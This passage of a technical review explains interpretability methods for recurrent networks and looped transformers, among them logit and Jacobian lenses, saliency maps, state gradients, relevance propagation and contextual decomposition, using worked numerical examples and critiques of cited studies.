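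In the extreme case of an LSTM with closed output gates, the hidden state is zero even if the cell state already holds the answer, so the readout returns only its bias. Until the gates opened, the plot would suggest that the network had not yet formed a prediction. The readout can also show a prediction forming when none is. If a unit counts words for most of a review and encodes the prediction only at the end, the rising count would look like a strengthening prediction.

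How much this matters depends on how the network was trained. A recurrent language model makes a prediction at every step, so its readout is trained on states throughout the text, but it predicts the next word rather than how the text will end. A review classifier is an intermediate case. Because reviews vary in length, its readout is trained on states reached after different numbers of words, but only at the end of a complete review.

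Transformer researchers apply the output layer to the states of earlier layers in the same way, and call the technique the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same objection to it and adds that the decoded words show, at most, what someone could recover from a state, not what the network uses.

### A separate readout for each kind of state

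One answer to the objection is to train a new readout on the earlier states. Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) did this in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, using an LSTM language model with two layers of 300 units, trained on the Penn Treebank. For each of 17 kinds of vector in the network, they trained a linear classifier to predict the next word from that vector alone. The 17 were the word's input vector and eight vectors from each layer, including the gates, the candidate, the cell state and the hidden state.

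This lets vectors with very different roles be described in the same way, by the words they predict. The tool draws each vector as a small bar chart of its most probable words, next to a coloured rectangle. The rectangle's colour shows the part of speech with the most probability among the top predictions, and it fades towards white when the probability is spread over several parts of speech. A reader can follow a prediction through the layers and gates within a single time step, which a plot of $h_t$ alone doesn't allow.

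Sawatzky and colleagues tried the tool on the sentence "we stand in solidarity," she emphasized. After the closing quotation mark, the network predicted a noun or a verb. The top layer's cell state pointed to function words instead, and the researchers suggested that the output gate had changed the prediction. After "she", the part of the cell state kept from the previous step still pointed to a noun. Once the network added information from the current step, both the cell state and the final prediction pointed to a verb.

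The classifiers' accuracy gives reason to doubt this account. Sawatzky and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The classifier for the top layer's hidden state scored 70, close to the network's own 66.5. But the account of the quotation depends on two other vectors, the top layer's cell state and the part of it kept from the previous step, and their classifiers scored "several orders of magnitude" worse than any other.

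The researchers attribute the poor scores to the cell state storing information for later steps and needing the output gate to select what matters now. That may be part of the reason. But the vocabulary has 14,787 words, so a linear classifier with its weights set to zero would give every word the same probability and score 14,787. Taken literally, "several orders of magnitude" above 70 means a score near or above that. A much higher score would point to a badly fitted classifier as well as missing information.

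Separate readouts also require many weights and a lot of training data. Each one needs about 4.4 million weights to connect 300 numbers to 14,787 words, and Sawatzky and colleagues used 20 million training examples for the full set. They limited these requirements by using the same classifier at every time step. Training one for each step would multiply the number of weights and leave few examples for steps that only long sentences reach. Separate readouts are also harder to interpret, because a newly trained readout is a probe and may find information that the network's own readout could never use.

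### Looped transformers: a prediction after every pass

Researchers have returned to the same questions with looped transformers, applying the output layer after each pass through the repeated block. Plotting the results shows how the prediction for a single word develops over depth, rather than across a text. The logit can also be split over depth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a transformer's final logit divides into one part per layer, because each layer adds its output to a running sum.

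Much of this work concerns Huginn-3.5B, a language model that runs two layers once, repeats a block of four layers, and then runs two closing layers once. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for signs that Huginn works through arithmetic problems step by step without writing the steps down. They ran the block 16 times and decoded the state after every layer in two ways. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly, while their "coda lens" first runs the two closing layers.

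The two lenses gave contradictory results for the same states. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". The final answer's rank, plotted across all layers, therefore rose and fell with every pass.

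The closing layers receive their input only from the fourth layer, so it makes sense that they decode that layer best. It is less clear why the logit lens fails at the fourth layer and works at the other three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the next pass and the closing layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many looped models each layer of the block settles towards its own fixed point. A single line drawn through all the layers can therefore keep zigzagging even after each layer's state has stopped changing. Plotting a separate curve for each layer avoids this.

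Lu and colleagues plotted layers separately when they looked for intermediate results. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, a model that works step by step should rank 6 above 7 at first. Over 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in rank, but the final answer ranked higher from the start. In most cases, the order reversed around the sixth pass. The researchers suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer using intermediate results, but they did not test this. They concluded that they had found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but noted that their tools might miss a subtler form.

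*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares Huginn with Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. Ouro's developers trained its output layer on the state at the end of every pass, and those are the states it can decode. At those points, the top decoded word matched the model's eventual output in 64–71% of cases, compared with 1–7% in the middle of a pass. For Huginn, the match rate was 15–25% throughout the repeated layers. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp differences between layers that Lu and colleagues found. The two teams used different prompts, and Wang and Reid counted exact matches while Lu and colleagues averaged ranks, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

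Wang and Reid also used a separate readout for each part of the model. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an earlier state affects a chosen later state, averaged over 1,000 texts. It uses this average to translate the earlier state into the later one's format, then applies the output layer. The lens produced only punctuation in Ouro's first three passes when the later state was the end of the whole computation, but it produced meaningful words when the later state was the end of each pass. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it produced "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass and "Italy" from the second pass on, although the prompt never mentions Italy.

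In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two passes before its target, so Wang and Reid needed a target at every pass. When they used only four targets, the uneven distances between the states and their targets made concepts seem to build up over the passes. This trend disappeared with the full set of targets. Because Huginn repeats the same weights, lenses fitted for different passes came out almost identical, so it may be enough to train one lens and use it for every pass.

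A simpler approach is to read only the state at the end of each pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight models. They argue that this needs no approximation, because every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass. This removes the mismatch between layers, but a state can still differ from those the output layer received in training. For example, they ran Ouro for six passes, though it was trained with four.

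In six of the eight models, the top prediction for 76–89% of the words in an answer was final after the first pass. Huginn's predictions developed more gradually, with only 33% final after one pass and 90% after 8 to 11 passes. Harder mathematics problems barely changed how often the top prediction switched. These percentages cover every word of an answer, including many that are easy to guess from the words before them, so they don't show that a model solves a whole problem in its first pass.

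A settled prediction can still be wrong. On prompt text, where the correct next word is known, later passes of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model tuned for reasoning changed 7.0% of its first guesses from wrong to right but 9.1% from right to wrong, whereas Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62%. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) also distinguishes agreement with the final answer from correctness. It explains that scores can keep changing after the answer has settled, because an update may raise all the candidates' scores together, widen the top candidate's lead, or raise a candidate that is too far behind to overtake it. A plot of only the top answer does not show these changes.

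Huginn's true intermediate steps, if it has any, are unknown, so nobody can check the decoded ones against them. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) avoided this problem by training small looped transformers on tasks with known steps. In one task, the model starts from an entity and follows a chain of relations, such as from a person to her mother and then to the mother's employer. They trained the models only on the final answer, using inputs of up to 12 tokens.

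In one design, the logit lens at the answer position recovered the correct intermediate entity after every pass, even on inputs of 15 tokens. In another, each entity appeared at the position of its own relation, and these readings moved along the chain as the passes continued. The second result partly answers the main objection, because training had never applied the readout at those positions. Liang and colleagues swapped in states from other examples and found that this redirected the later steps, which confirmed that the decoded states mattered. But on some tasks their models also reached correct answers without representing every intermediate step. Huginn may have taken similar shortcuts on the arithmetic problems, which would have left no intermediate result for Lu and colleagues to decode.

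## How strongly does the prediction depend on each earlier input?

The final prediction's dependence on each earlier input is usually measured by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that input. A plot of the gradient's size at every input is called a saliency map. An intermediate readout can show that the prediction for a film review changed at "powerful", but it doesn't show how much the final prediction, 100 words later, still depends on that word.

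Let $y = u \cdot h_T$ be the final logit for one class. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = u^\top \, \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The rightmost factor converts a small change in the input into a change in the state at step $t$. Each Jacobian carries that change forward by one step, and $u$ converts the resulting change in the final state into a change in the logit. In the plain tanh network, each Jacobian is $W$ with its rows scaled by the slopes of tanh. A change to an input 100 steps before the end is multiplied by 100 of these matrices, and a change to the last input is multiplied by none.

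In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, every Jacobian is 0.5, so the sensitivities to the four inputs are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Because this network is linear, the saliency map for the sequence 4, 0, 0, 1 is the same as for any other four inputs. In a tanh network, the slopes depend on the states, so the map can differ between sequences.

If the input is a word vector, the gradient has one number for each coordinate, and most maps show only the gradient's length. For stacked networks, *Gating Revisited* (2019) describes two kinds of Jacobian, one across time and one across layers. The full gradient is the sum of the products of these Jacobians along every path through the grid of time steps and layers, so products with opposite signs can cancel.

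### Why the product shrinks or grows

If every step multiplied a change by 0.9, only 0.003% of it would remain after 100 steps. If every step multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. A matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, and its largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. If $\sigma_W$ is the largest singular value of $W$ and $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, then

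$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_t} \right\rVert \le (\gamma\, \sigma_W)^{\,T-t}$$

Pascanu and colleagues use this kind of bound to show when gradients must vanish. The steepest slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function σ. With tanh, the influence of early inputs must therefore shrink exponentially if $\sigma_W$ is below 1. A value above 1 allows growth but doesn't guarantee it, because the slope of tanh falls below 1 once a unit moves away from zero. Pascanu and colleagues state the condition with the largest eigenvalue of $W$, which works for a linear network. With an activation function, their proof requires the largest singular value, which *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) uses.

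An LSTM has an additional route through its cell state. With the gates held fixed, the forget gate $f_t$ multiplies any change in $c_{t-1}$ as it passes to $c_t$, so the change fades at the same rate as a stored value. The gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so the full gradient includes other routes through the weight matrices.

A 2012 drawing by Alex Graves, reprinted in *Data-Driven and Theory-Guided Pseudo-Spectral Seismic Imaging Using Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2025), shades each state of an unrolled network by its sensitivity to the first input. The shading fades from left to right because, according to the caption, the network "forgets the first inputs". Forgetting is one possible reason for a fading gradient, but a gradient can also vanish while the network stores the input perfectly.

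### Connectivity: which characters affect the suggested word

*Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) uses gradients to compare a GRU, an LSTM and a Nested LSTM, which uses a second LSTM to update its cell state, on an autocomplete task. After each character, including the space before a word, the network predicts the whole word, which is easier to judge than a single next letter. The GRU was 52.01% accurate, the LSTM 51.40% and the Nested LSTM 47.10%.

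Madsen's visualization colours each earlier character by its connectivity, which is the size of the gradient of the correct word's logit with respect to that character. A reader can select any character in the text to see which earlier characters affected the correct word's score at that point.

The word "grammar" appears twice in the example text. The first time, no network suggested it until it had received at least four of the word's letters. The second time, the GRU suggested it after one letter, while the other two networks again needed at least four. When only the first letters were available, the GRU's connectivity extended to earlier words, and it shifted to the letters of "grammar" as more of them appeared.

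Madsen checked this pattern by measuring accuracy after each number of letters the network had read in a word. The GRU did better with few letters and the LSTM with more, a difference hidden by their nearly equal overall accuracies. This result supports his interpretation better than any single map, because it covers the whole test set and doesn't rely on gradients.

In a third example, the LSTM's connectivity after the first letter of "schools" covered almost the entire sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct. Madsen concluded that the LSTM could memorize over long distances without understanding the context. However, this example is harder to interpret because the map shows what affected the score for "schools", which the network did not suggest. A map for one of the words it did suggest might look quite different.

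He warns that the maps compare networks only on a specific example, and that the results may not hold for other data sets or training settings. He also trained only one network of each kind, so some of the differences may come from the random starting weights.

### State gradients: averages over a whole text

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, replaced single examples with an average over a text. They also measured the effect of a word on a later state instead of on the prediction. For a delay of $\tau$ words, they computed

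$$\bar G_\tau = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial e_{t-\tau}}$$

where $e_{t-\tau}$ is the vector of the word read $\tau$ steps earlier. Their LSTM language model had 64-dimensional word vectors and 256 units, so this matrix has 16,384 entries.

Singular value decomposition makes the matrix easier to read by finding perpendicular directions in the space of word vectors and ordering them by how far a small step in each direction moves the later state. Each singular value is the distance the state moves per unit of step. If the first is 2 and the second is 0.1, a small step in the first direction moves the state 20 times as far as an equal step in the second. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to label the directions in advance.

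On the Penn Treebank, the singular values dropped sharply over the first five words or so, but some influence remained after more than 20. The largest singular value made up a growing share of the total, reaching 16% at a delay of 29. The LSTM therefore kept fewer and fewer properties of a word as it read on. To follow one property, the researchers took the difference between two average word vectors, such as those for singular and plural nouns, and multiplied it by the matrix. At every delay except zero, the difference between common and proper nouns affected the state more than the difference between singular and plural nouns.

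These numbers depend on the scale of the word vectors. Doubling every word vector and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's predictions unchanged but halves every gradient. A follow-up by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Pronouns had the largest effect on the state in the 2018 results, but in the follow-up nouns and verbs did, and pronouns ranked below adjectives and adverbs. The researchers had also fixed a preprocessing fault and trained on longer passages, so the rescaling may not explain the whole change.

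The follow-up also compared the trained LSTM with the same network before training. In the untrained network, the largest singular value decayed exponentially. After training, it was larger and decayed more slowly. This control is useful because even an untrained network produces a smooth, plausible picture of fading memory, and the comparison shows that the slower decay was learned. The researchers drew the starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05. If the biases are also near zero, such weights put every forget gate near 0.5, so the cell state loses about half of its content at every step.

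Verwimp and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial language in which they knew what the network had to store. One token appears once, a second appears 15 times, a third appears once, and the first then appears 15 more times. An LSTM learned this pattern almost perfectly. The influence of the first token's initial occurrence fell, rose again as the token's return approached, and was small after 32 steps. A classifier trained on the states could identify the token until about the same point. In this case, the gradient closely followed the network's memory, including a rise that simple exponential decay would rule out.

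In ordinary text, rare words had a larger and longer-lasting effect than common ones. According to the fitted curves, the influence of "the" halved about every word, and that of "congressional" about every six words. The researchers attribute this to rare words usually carrying more meaning. Part of the difference may come from averaging the gradients before computing the singular values. If a word moves a unit up in one context and down in another, the two gradients cancel. This has many chances to happen for a word that occurs thousands of times, but can't happen for one that occurs only once.

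State gradients also leave out the readout, so a word's gradient may be large because the word affects parts of the state that the prediction never uses. *X-VMamba* (2025) uses a tool from control theory to measure how strongly each input can influence the state of a state-space model, and this measure has the same limitation.

### RNNbow: gradients of the training loss

Gradients also drive training, and a picture of training gradients can look much like a saliency map. Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, in *RNNbow*, plot the gradient of the training loss with respect to the recurrent weights $W$. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Since the network uses $W$ at every step and makes a prediction at every step, the gradient is a double sum:

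$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{t} \sum_{j \le t} \left(\text{effect on the loss at step } t \text{ of using } W \text{ at step } j\right)$$

Ordinary training software adds these terms together. RNNbow keeps them separate and draws a bar for each step $j$, with a segment for each later step $t$ whose error contributed to it. When the user points to one prediction, highlighting shows how far back that prediction's error reaches. Keeping the terms separate takes much more computation, so Cashman and colleagues recorded them for only one batch in 100.

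A plain recurrent network with 100 units was trained on Linux source code. Early in training, most of each bar came from errors at most two characters away. Later, more of it came from errors further ahead, which suggests that the network was learning longer dependencies. Even so, the gradients became negligible after two to five characters. The largest gradient occurred in a "for" loop, where the network predicted "a" instead of an opening parenthesis.

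These bars show what the network is learning from its errors, not why it made a prediction. For the usual softmax loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is the predicted probability minus 1. When the network gives the correct character a probability of 0.99, this factor is only −0.01, and every bar from that prediction nearly disappears, even though the prediction may depend heavily on a character ten steps earlier. A network can also retain information for more steps than its training gradient covers, as Karpathy and colleagues found with their quote unit.

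### Vanishing saliency

Researchers use saliency maps to find which parts of a recording mattered, such as the moments in a brain scan that reveal what a person was doing. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether the maps of an LSTM can do this. They approximated its Jacobian as

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

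and concluded that saliency fades as the forget gates multiply. This approximation exaggerates the decay, because it applies the output gate again at every step. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output gate of 0.5, it leaves less than $10^{-30}$ of a change after 100 steps. Along the cell state, the output gate applies only once, at the end, so about 18% remains before the final tanh slope. How quickly saliency fades in a trained LSTM is therefore a question for experiments.

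Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block came early (steps 0–30), in the middle (30–70) or late (70–100). They scored each map's overlap with the input values by summing the smaller of the two values at every point and dividing by the sum of the larger. Because the input values include noise, even a map that marked exactly the right block would score well below 1.

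| Network | Early signal: accuracy, overlap | Middle signal: accuracy, overlap | Late signal: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100.0%, 0.001 | 100.0%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0%, 0.103 | 100.0%, 0.124 | 100.0%, 0.110 |

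The LSTM's blank map for early signals may be correct, because the network classified these sequences at close to the chance rate of 50% and had apparently not learned to use the signal. The middle signals provide stronger evidence that a map can miss a signal the network uses. The LSTM classified 98.6% of them correctly, which is possible only if it used the signal, but its map still missed it. The max pooling network, which takes each unit's largest value over all steps, provides similar evidence for early signals. It was 99.9% accurate, but its map had an overlap of only 0.002.

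Some mismatch is inevitable, because Ismail and colleagues marked the entire block they had added to the data as important. The block repeats the same signal over 30 or 40 steps, so a network could classify the sequence from a few of those steps and ignore the rest. An accurate map would then cover only part of the block. Partial coverage can't explain an overlap of 0.000, but it may help explain why the score was so low even for late signals.

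### Input-cell attention

To make early inputs visible, Ismail and colleagues changed the network. In an ordinary LSTM, the cell reads only $x_t$ at step $t$. With input-cell attention, it reads a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. If $X_t$ is the matrix whose rows are $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the network computes

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

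Each row of $A_t$ contains one weight per time step, and the weights add up to 1, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs. In the experiments, the LSTM received the average of these rows in place of $x_t$. The first input can then reach the last state without passing through a chain of Jacobians. With attention added only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in an ordinary LSTM but still faded.

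The maps became much better, as the table shows, but accuracy was sometimes lower. When the block's position varied between sequences, input-cell attention reached only 77.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for self-attention. The input-cell attention map still had the higher overlap, 0.104 against 0.060.

Ismail and colleagues also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, yet more than 70% of the values in the top tenth of the ordinary LSTM's saliency map came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the values ranked highest in the input-cell attention network's map lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the ordinary LSTM relied on inputs that its own map had ranked too low.

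The ordinary map may still have shown sensitivity correctly. A small disturbance during the rest period could have changed the output more than a similar disturbance during the task, just as the last input in the one-unit network has the highest sensitivity. If so, the mistake would be to treat sensitivity as a measure of where the useful information came from.

A map from the modified network can suggest where to look in the original, as in the brain-scan test, but it doesn't show how the original made its predictions. The modification may still be worthwhile for someone who has not yet chosen a network. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), adding attention to a recurrent model of hospital records did not reduce its accuracy, and maps that combined attention with gradients were among the most faithful.

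Temporal saliency rescaling changes the saliency map without changing the network. As *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) describes it, the method masks one time step and measures how much the whole map changes. It then does the same for each feature at that step and multiplies the two scores. Each mask requires recomputing the map, so long recordings with many features take a lot of computation.

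### Large effects with almost no gradient

A gradient can be tiny even when an input determines the output. Suppose a network computes tanh(3x) and the input is 1. The output is 0.995 and the gradient is about 0.03. If the gradient stayed constant, lowering the input to 0 would reduce the output by only 0.03, but the output actually falls to 0. The gradient at 1 is small because the function has saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum that small changes in the input barely affect it. At an input of 0, the gradient is 3, so a saliency map would be brightest where the input adds nothing to the output.

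In a recurrent network, this can happen at every step. Consider

$$h_t = \tanh(3\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

with a starting state of 0. If the first input is 3 and ten zeros follow, the state rises to 0.995 and stays there. If the first input is −3, it stays at −0.995. The final state reveals the sign of the first input, however many zeros come in between. But each Jacobian is only about 0.03, so the gradient with respect to the first input is below $10^{-16}$ after ten steps. The last input, which was 0, has a gradient of 0.01 and would be the brightest point on the map.

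Pascanu and colleagues explain this kind of vanishing by comparing the network to a physical system that settles into a stable state and returns to it after small disturbances. A memory must behave this way to survive noise, so reliable storage can itself make the gradient vanish. This may also explain the blank maps for middle signals, if the LSTM had settled on a class by step 70 and held it through 30 steps of noise. Ismail and colleagues did not test this explanation.

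The gradient can also be far too large. If the first input is 0, the state in the example stays at 0, every Jacobian is 3, and the gradient after ten steps is 59,049. Based on that gradient, raising the first input by 0.001 should raise the final state by about 59, but the final state only rises to 0.995. This happens because 0 lies between two stable values, and a tiny change in the first input determines which one the state reaches.

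Testing larger changes to the inputs avoids some of these errors. Occlusion, which removes an input and runs the network again, would detect the first input's effect in the saturated example. Gradient times input would miss it, because the gradient is near zero and multiplying it by 3 still gives a value near zero.

### Tests on newer models

State-space models have the same product of factors in a simpler form. In Mamba, a diagonal matrix $A_t$ with entries between 0 and 1 multiplies the previous state, much as a forget gate does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that the gradient from an input to a later output of one such layer shrinks at least exponentially with distance. The largest entry of $A_t$ sets the rate. This decay can still be slow. If the largest entry is 0.9999 at every step, about 90% of a change can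 remain after 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the gradient against distance for Mamba models of several sizes. The plots were nearly straight lines both before and during training, which means the gradient decayed roughly exponentially with distance. Training had slowed the decay in Verwimp and colleagues' LSTM, but in Mamba the exponential pattern remained. Wang and colleagues concluded that the preference for recent inputs comes from the model's design and not only from the text.

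They then tested whether predictions follow the same pattern as the gradients. They trained models to classify small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added noise to either the first 32 or the last 32 pixels. Noise at the start lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%. Noise at the end lowered it to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 44.7% with noise at the start and to 53.5% with noise at the end. So the gradients had correctly shown which end of the sequence Mamba depended on more. But the last 32 pixels are the bottom row of the image, which rarely shows what the object is, so high sensitivity again didn't mean the input was informative.

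Plain gradients have done less well at ranking individual inputs. *MambaLRP* (2024) altered inputs to Mamba models in order of their scores and recorded how the predictions changed. On both text and images, maps based on Mamba's equivalent of attention did better than purely gradient-based ones. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over inputs ranging from a blank baseline to the actual input, improved on the plain gradient. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) report that their method did better still on VMamba, an image model. Both papers introduced competing methods, so the researchers had an interest in the result.

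Integrated gradients has also done well in other recent tests. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* recommends it for models without attention, although it requires a lot of computation. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026), it was among the most faithful methods for explaining predictions of a user's next choice. But that result comes from two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec, in which an early input can reach the output without passing through every later step, so it doesn't show that gradients work equally well in recurrent networks.

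For some signals, even an accurate map over time steps may not show what the network detects. If a network detects a rhythm of ten beats per second, its prediction depends a little on every moment of the recording, so the map marks all of them without revealing the rhythm. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) calculates saliency for other descriptions of the signal, such as its frequencies. For the rhythm detector, this map could have a single peak at ten beats per second.

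## What share of the prediction came from each input?

The most direct way to measure an input's contribution is occlusion, which replaces the input at step $t$ with zeros, runs the network again and takes the drop in the prediction as that input's score:

$$R_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_T) - f(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,0,\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

Here $f$ is the logit of one class, though some researchers use its probability instead. Gradient times input estimates the same drop by multiplying each number in the input by its gradient and, for a word vector, adding up the products. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion needs an extra run for every input.

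In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, multiplying the inputs 4, 0, 0 and 1 by their gradients gives 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to the prediction of 1.5. Occlusion gives the same numbers. Replacing the 4 with 0, for example, lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1.

### Why nonlinear networks have no single correct division

The two methods agree here because each input adds the same amount to the prediction whatever the other inputs are, which is not true in a nonlinear network. Suppose the prediction is $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 2, which gives 0.999. Removing either input still leaves tanh(2), or 0.964, so occlusion gives each input a score of only 0.035. Gradient times input gives each about 0.003. With either method, the two scores add up to only a small fraction of the prediction.

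Starting from zero and adding the inputs one at a time accounts for the whole prediction, but each input's share depends on the order. The first input added gets 0.964 and the second gets 0.035. Averaging over both orders gives each input about 0.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

Gates raise a similar problem because they multiply. If a gate of 0.5 scales a signal of 4, the result is 2. Setting either factor to zero makes the result zero, so occlusion credits each factor with 2, for a total of 4. Gradient times input gives the same credits. The shares would add up correctly if each factor got 1, or if the signal got 2 and the gate got nothing. Requiring the shares to add up to the prediction doesn't determine which split is right, and methods for recurrent networks differ mainly in which split they use.

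### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit at the output and passes it backward through the network as "relevance". Each unit divides all the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, so the relevance that reaches the inputs should add up to the logit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this conservation rule to the law that the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

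Most of an LSTM's computation consists of weighted sums. If unit $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$ from the values $a_j$ of the units below it, each of those units receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) explains the proportional rule using the example of a person with two jobs. If she earns 600 from one job and 400 from the other and keeps 700 after tax, the rule attributes 420 of that to the first job and 280 to the second, regardless of how the tax is calculated. In the network, tanh takes the place of the tax, and relevance passes through it unchanged.

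When terms of opposite sign nearly cancel, their shares can be much larger than the total. If the two terms are 1 and −0.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero, but it also absorbs some relevance. Any bias in the sum also receives a share, which is not passed back to the inputs. The input scores may therefore not add up exactly to the logit.

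The cell state is a sum of two terms, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$, so the same rule applies. Arras and colleagues work backward through the steps for a simplified LSTM in which the candidate depends only on the current input. For one unit, the relevance of what the network wrote at step $t$ is

$$R(i_t g_t) = \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T} \cdot \big(f_{t+1} f_{t+2} \cdots f_T\big) \cdot i_t g_t$$

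The first factor is the same for every step. The last factor is the amount written, and the product of forget gates is the fraction of that amount left at the end. The one-unit network behaves like a cell that has a forget gate of 0.5 and writes each input unchanged. The 4 written at step 1 therefore has a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, and the scores for the four steps are again 0.5, 0, 0 and 1.

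Arras and colleagues note that relevance shrinks exponentially with distance unless the forget gates equal 1, so only the last few steps receive any. As with gradients, this decay can be slow when the gates are close to 1.

### How much credit should a gate get?

The formula above assumes that wherever a gate multiplies a signal, all the relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. One argument for this "signal-takes-all" rule is that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

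Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They approximate the relevance of the product as a constant times $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums that feed the gate and the signal. To divide this relevance between the gate and the signal, they compare the actual point $(z_g, z_s)$ with the nearest point where the product is zero. Since $\sigma$ never reaches zero, that point has $z_s = 0$ and the same $z_g$. Only the signal changes between the two points, so it receives all the relevance.

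With tanh, the calculation is only approximate. At $z_s = 2$, the linear estimate it relies on is more than twice the true value. The conclusion also depends on zero being the right comparison. Someone who wanted to know why a gate was open this time might compare it with its average value instead, and the gate would then receive a share of the prediction.

The main objection is that gates can carry information, as Arras and colleagues themselves demonstrate. In their experiment, an agent moves along a line, collecting coins and a money bag, and only coins collected after the bag count towards the reward. The researchers trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the final reward from the agent's moves, then propagated the prediction back to the individual events.

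Signal-takes-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the money bag. According to the researchers, the network had stored the fact that the agent had the money bag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The money bag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate. A heatmap made with this rule would leave the money bag blank, even though the coins would have been worthless without it.

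Two other rules did detect the money bag. One gives half the relevance to the gate. The other divides it in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal, although the network multiplies them rather than adding them. A gate value of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 sum to 0.1, so the gate would receive 5 times the relevance being divided and the signal −4 times. Arras and colleagues needed a much larger $\epsilon$ to keep this rule stable on a standard LSTM.

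The researchers also propose changing the LSTM to make it easier to divide the prediction among the inputs. In one version, the forget gate is always 1, candidates are always positive, and the input can reach the memory only through the candidate. Contributions then can't cancel or fade inside a cell. The researchers expect such a network to solve many of the same problems, perhaps with more memory cells, but its scores would not explain an already trained standard LSTM.

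### Contextual decomposition: scoring a phrase

Scores for single words don't show how words work together. Contextual decomposition, introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, scores a whole phrase by splitting every state of the LSTM into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The β parts come from the chosen phrase alone. The γ parts come from everything else, including any interaction between the phrase and other words. All four start at zero, and the method updates them as the LSTM reads the text:

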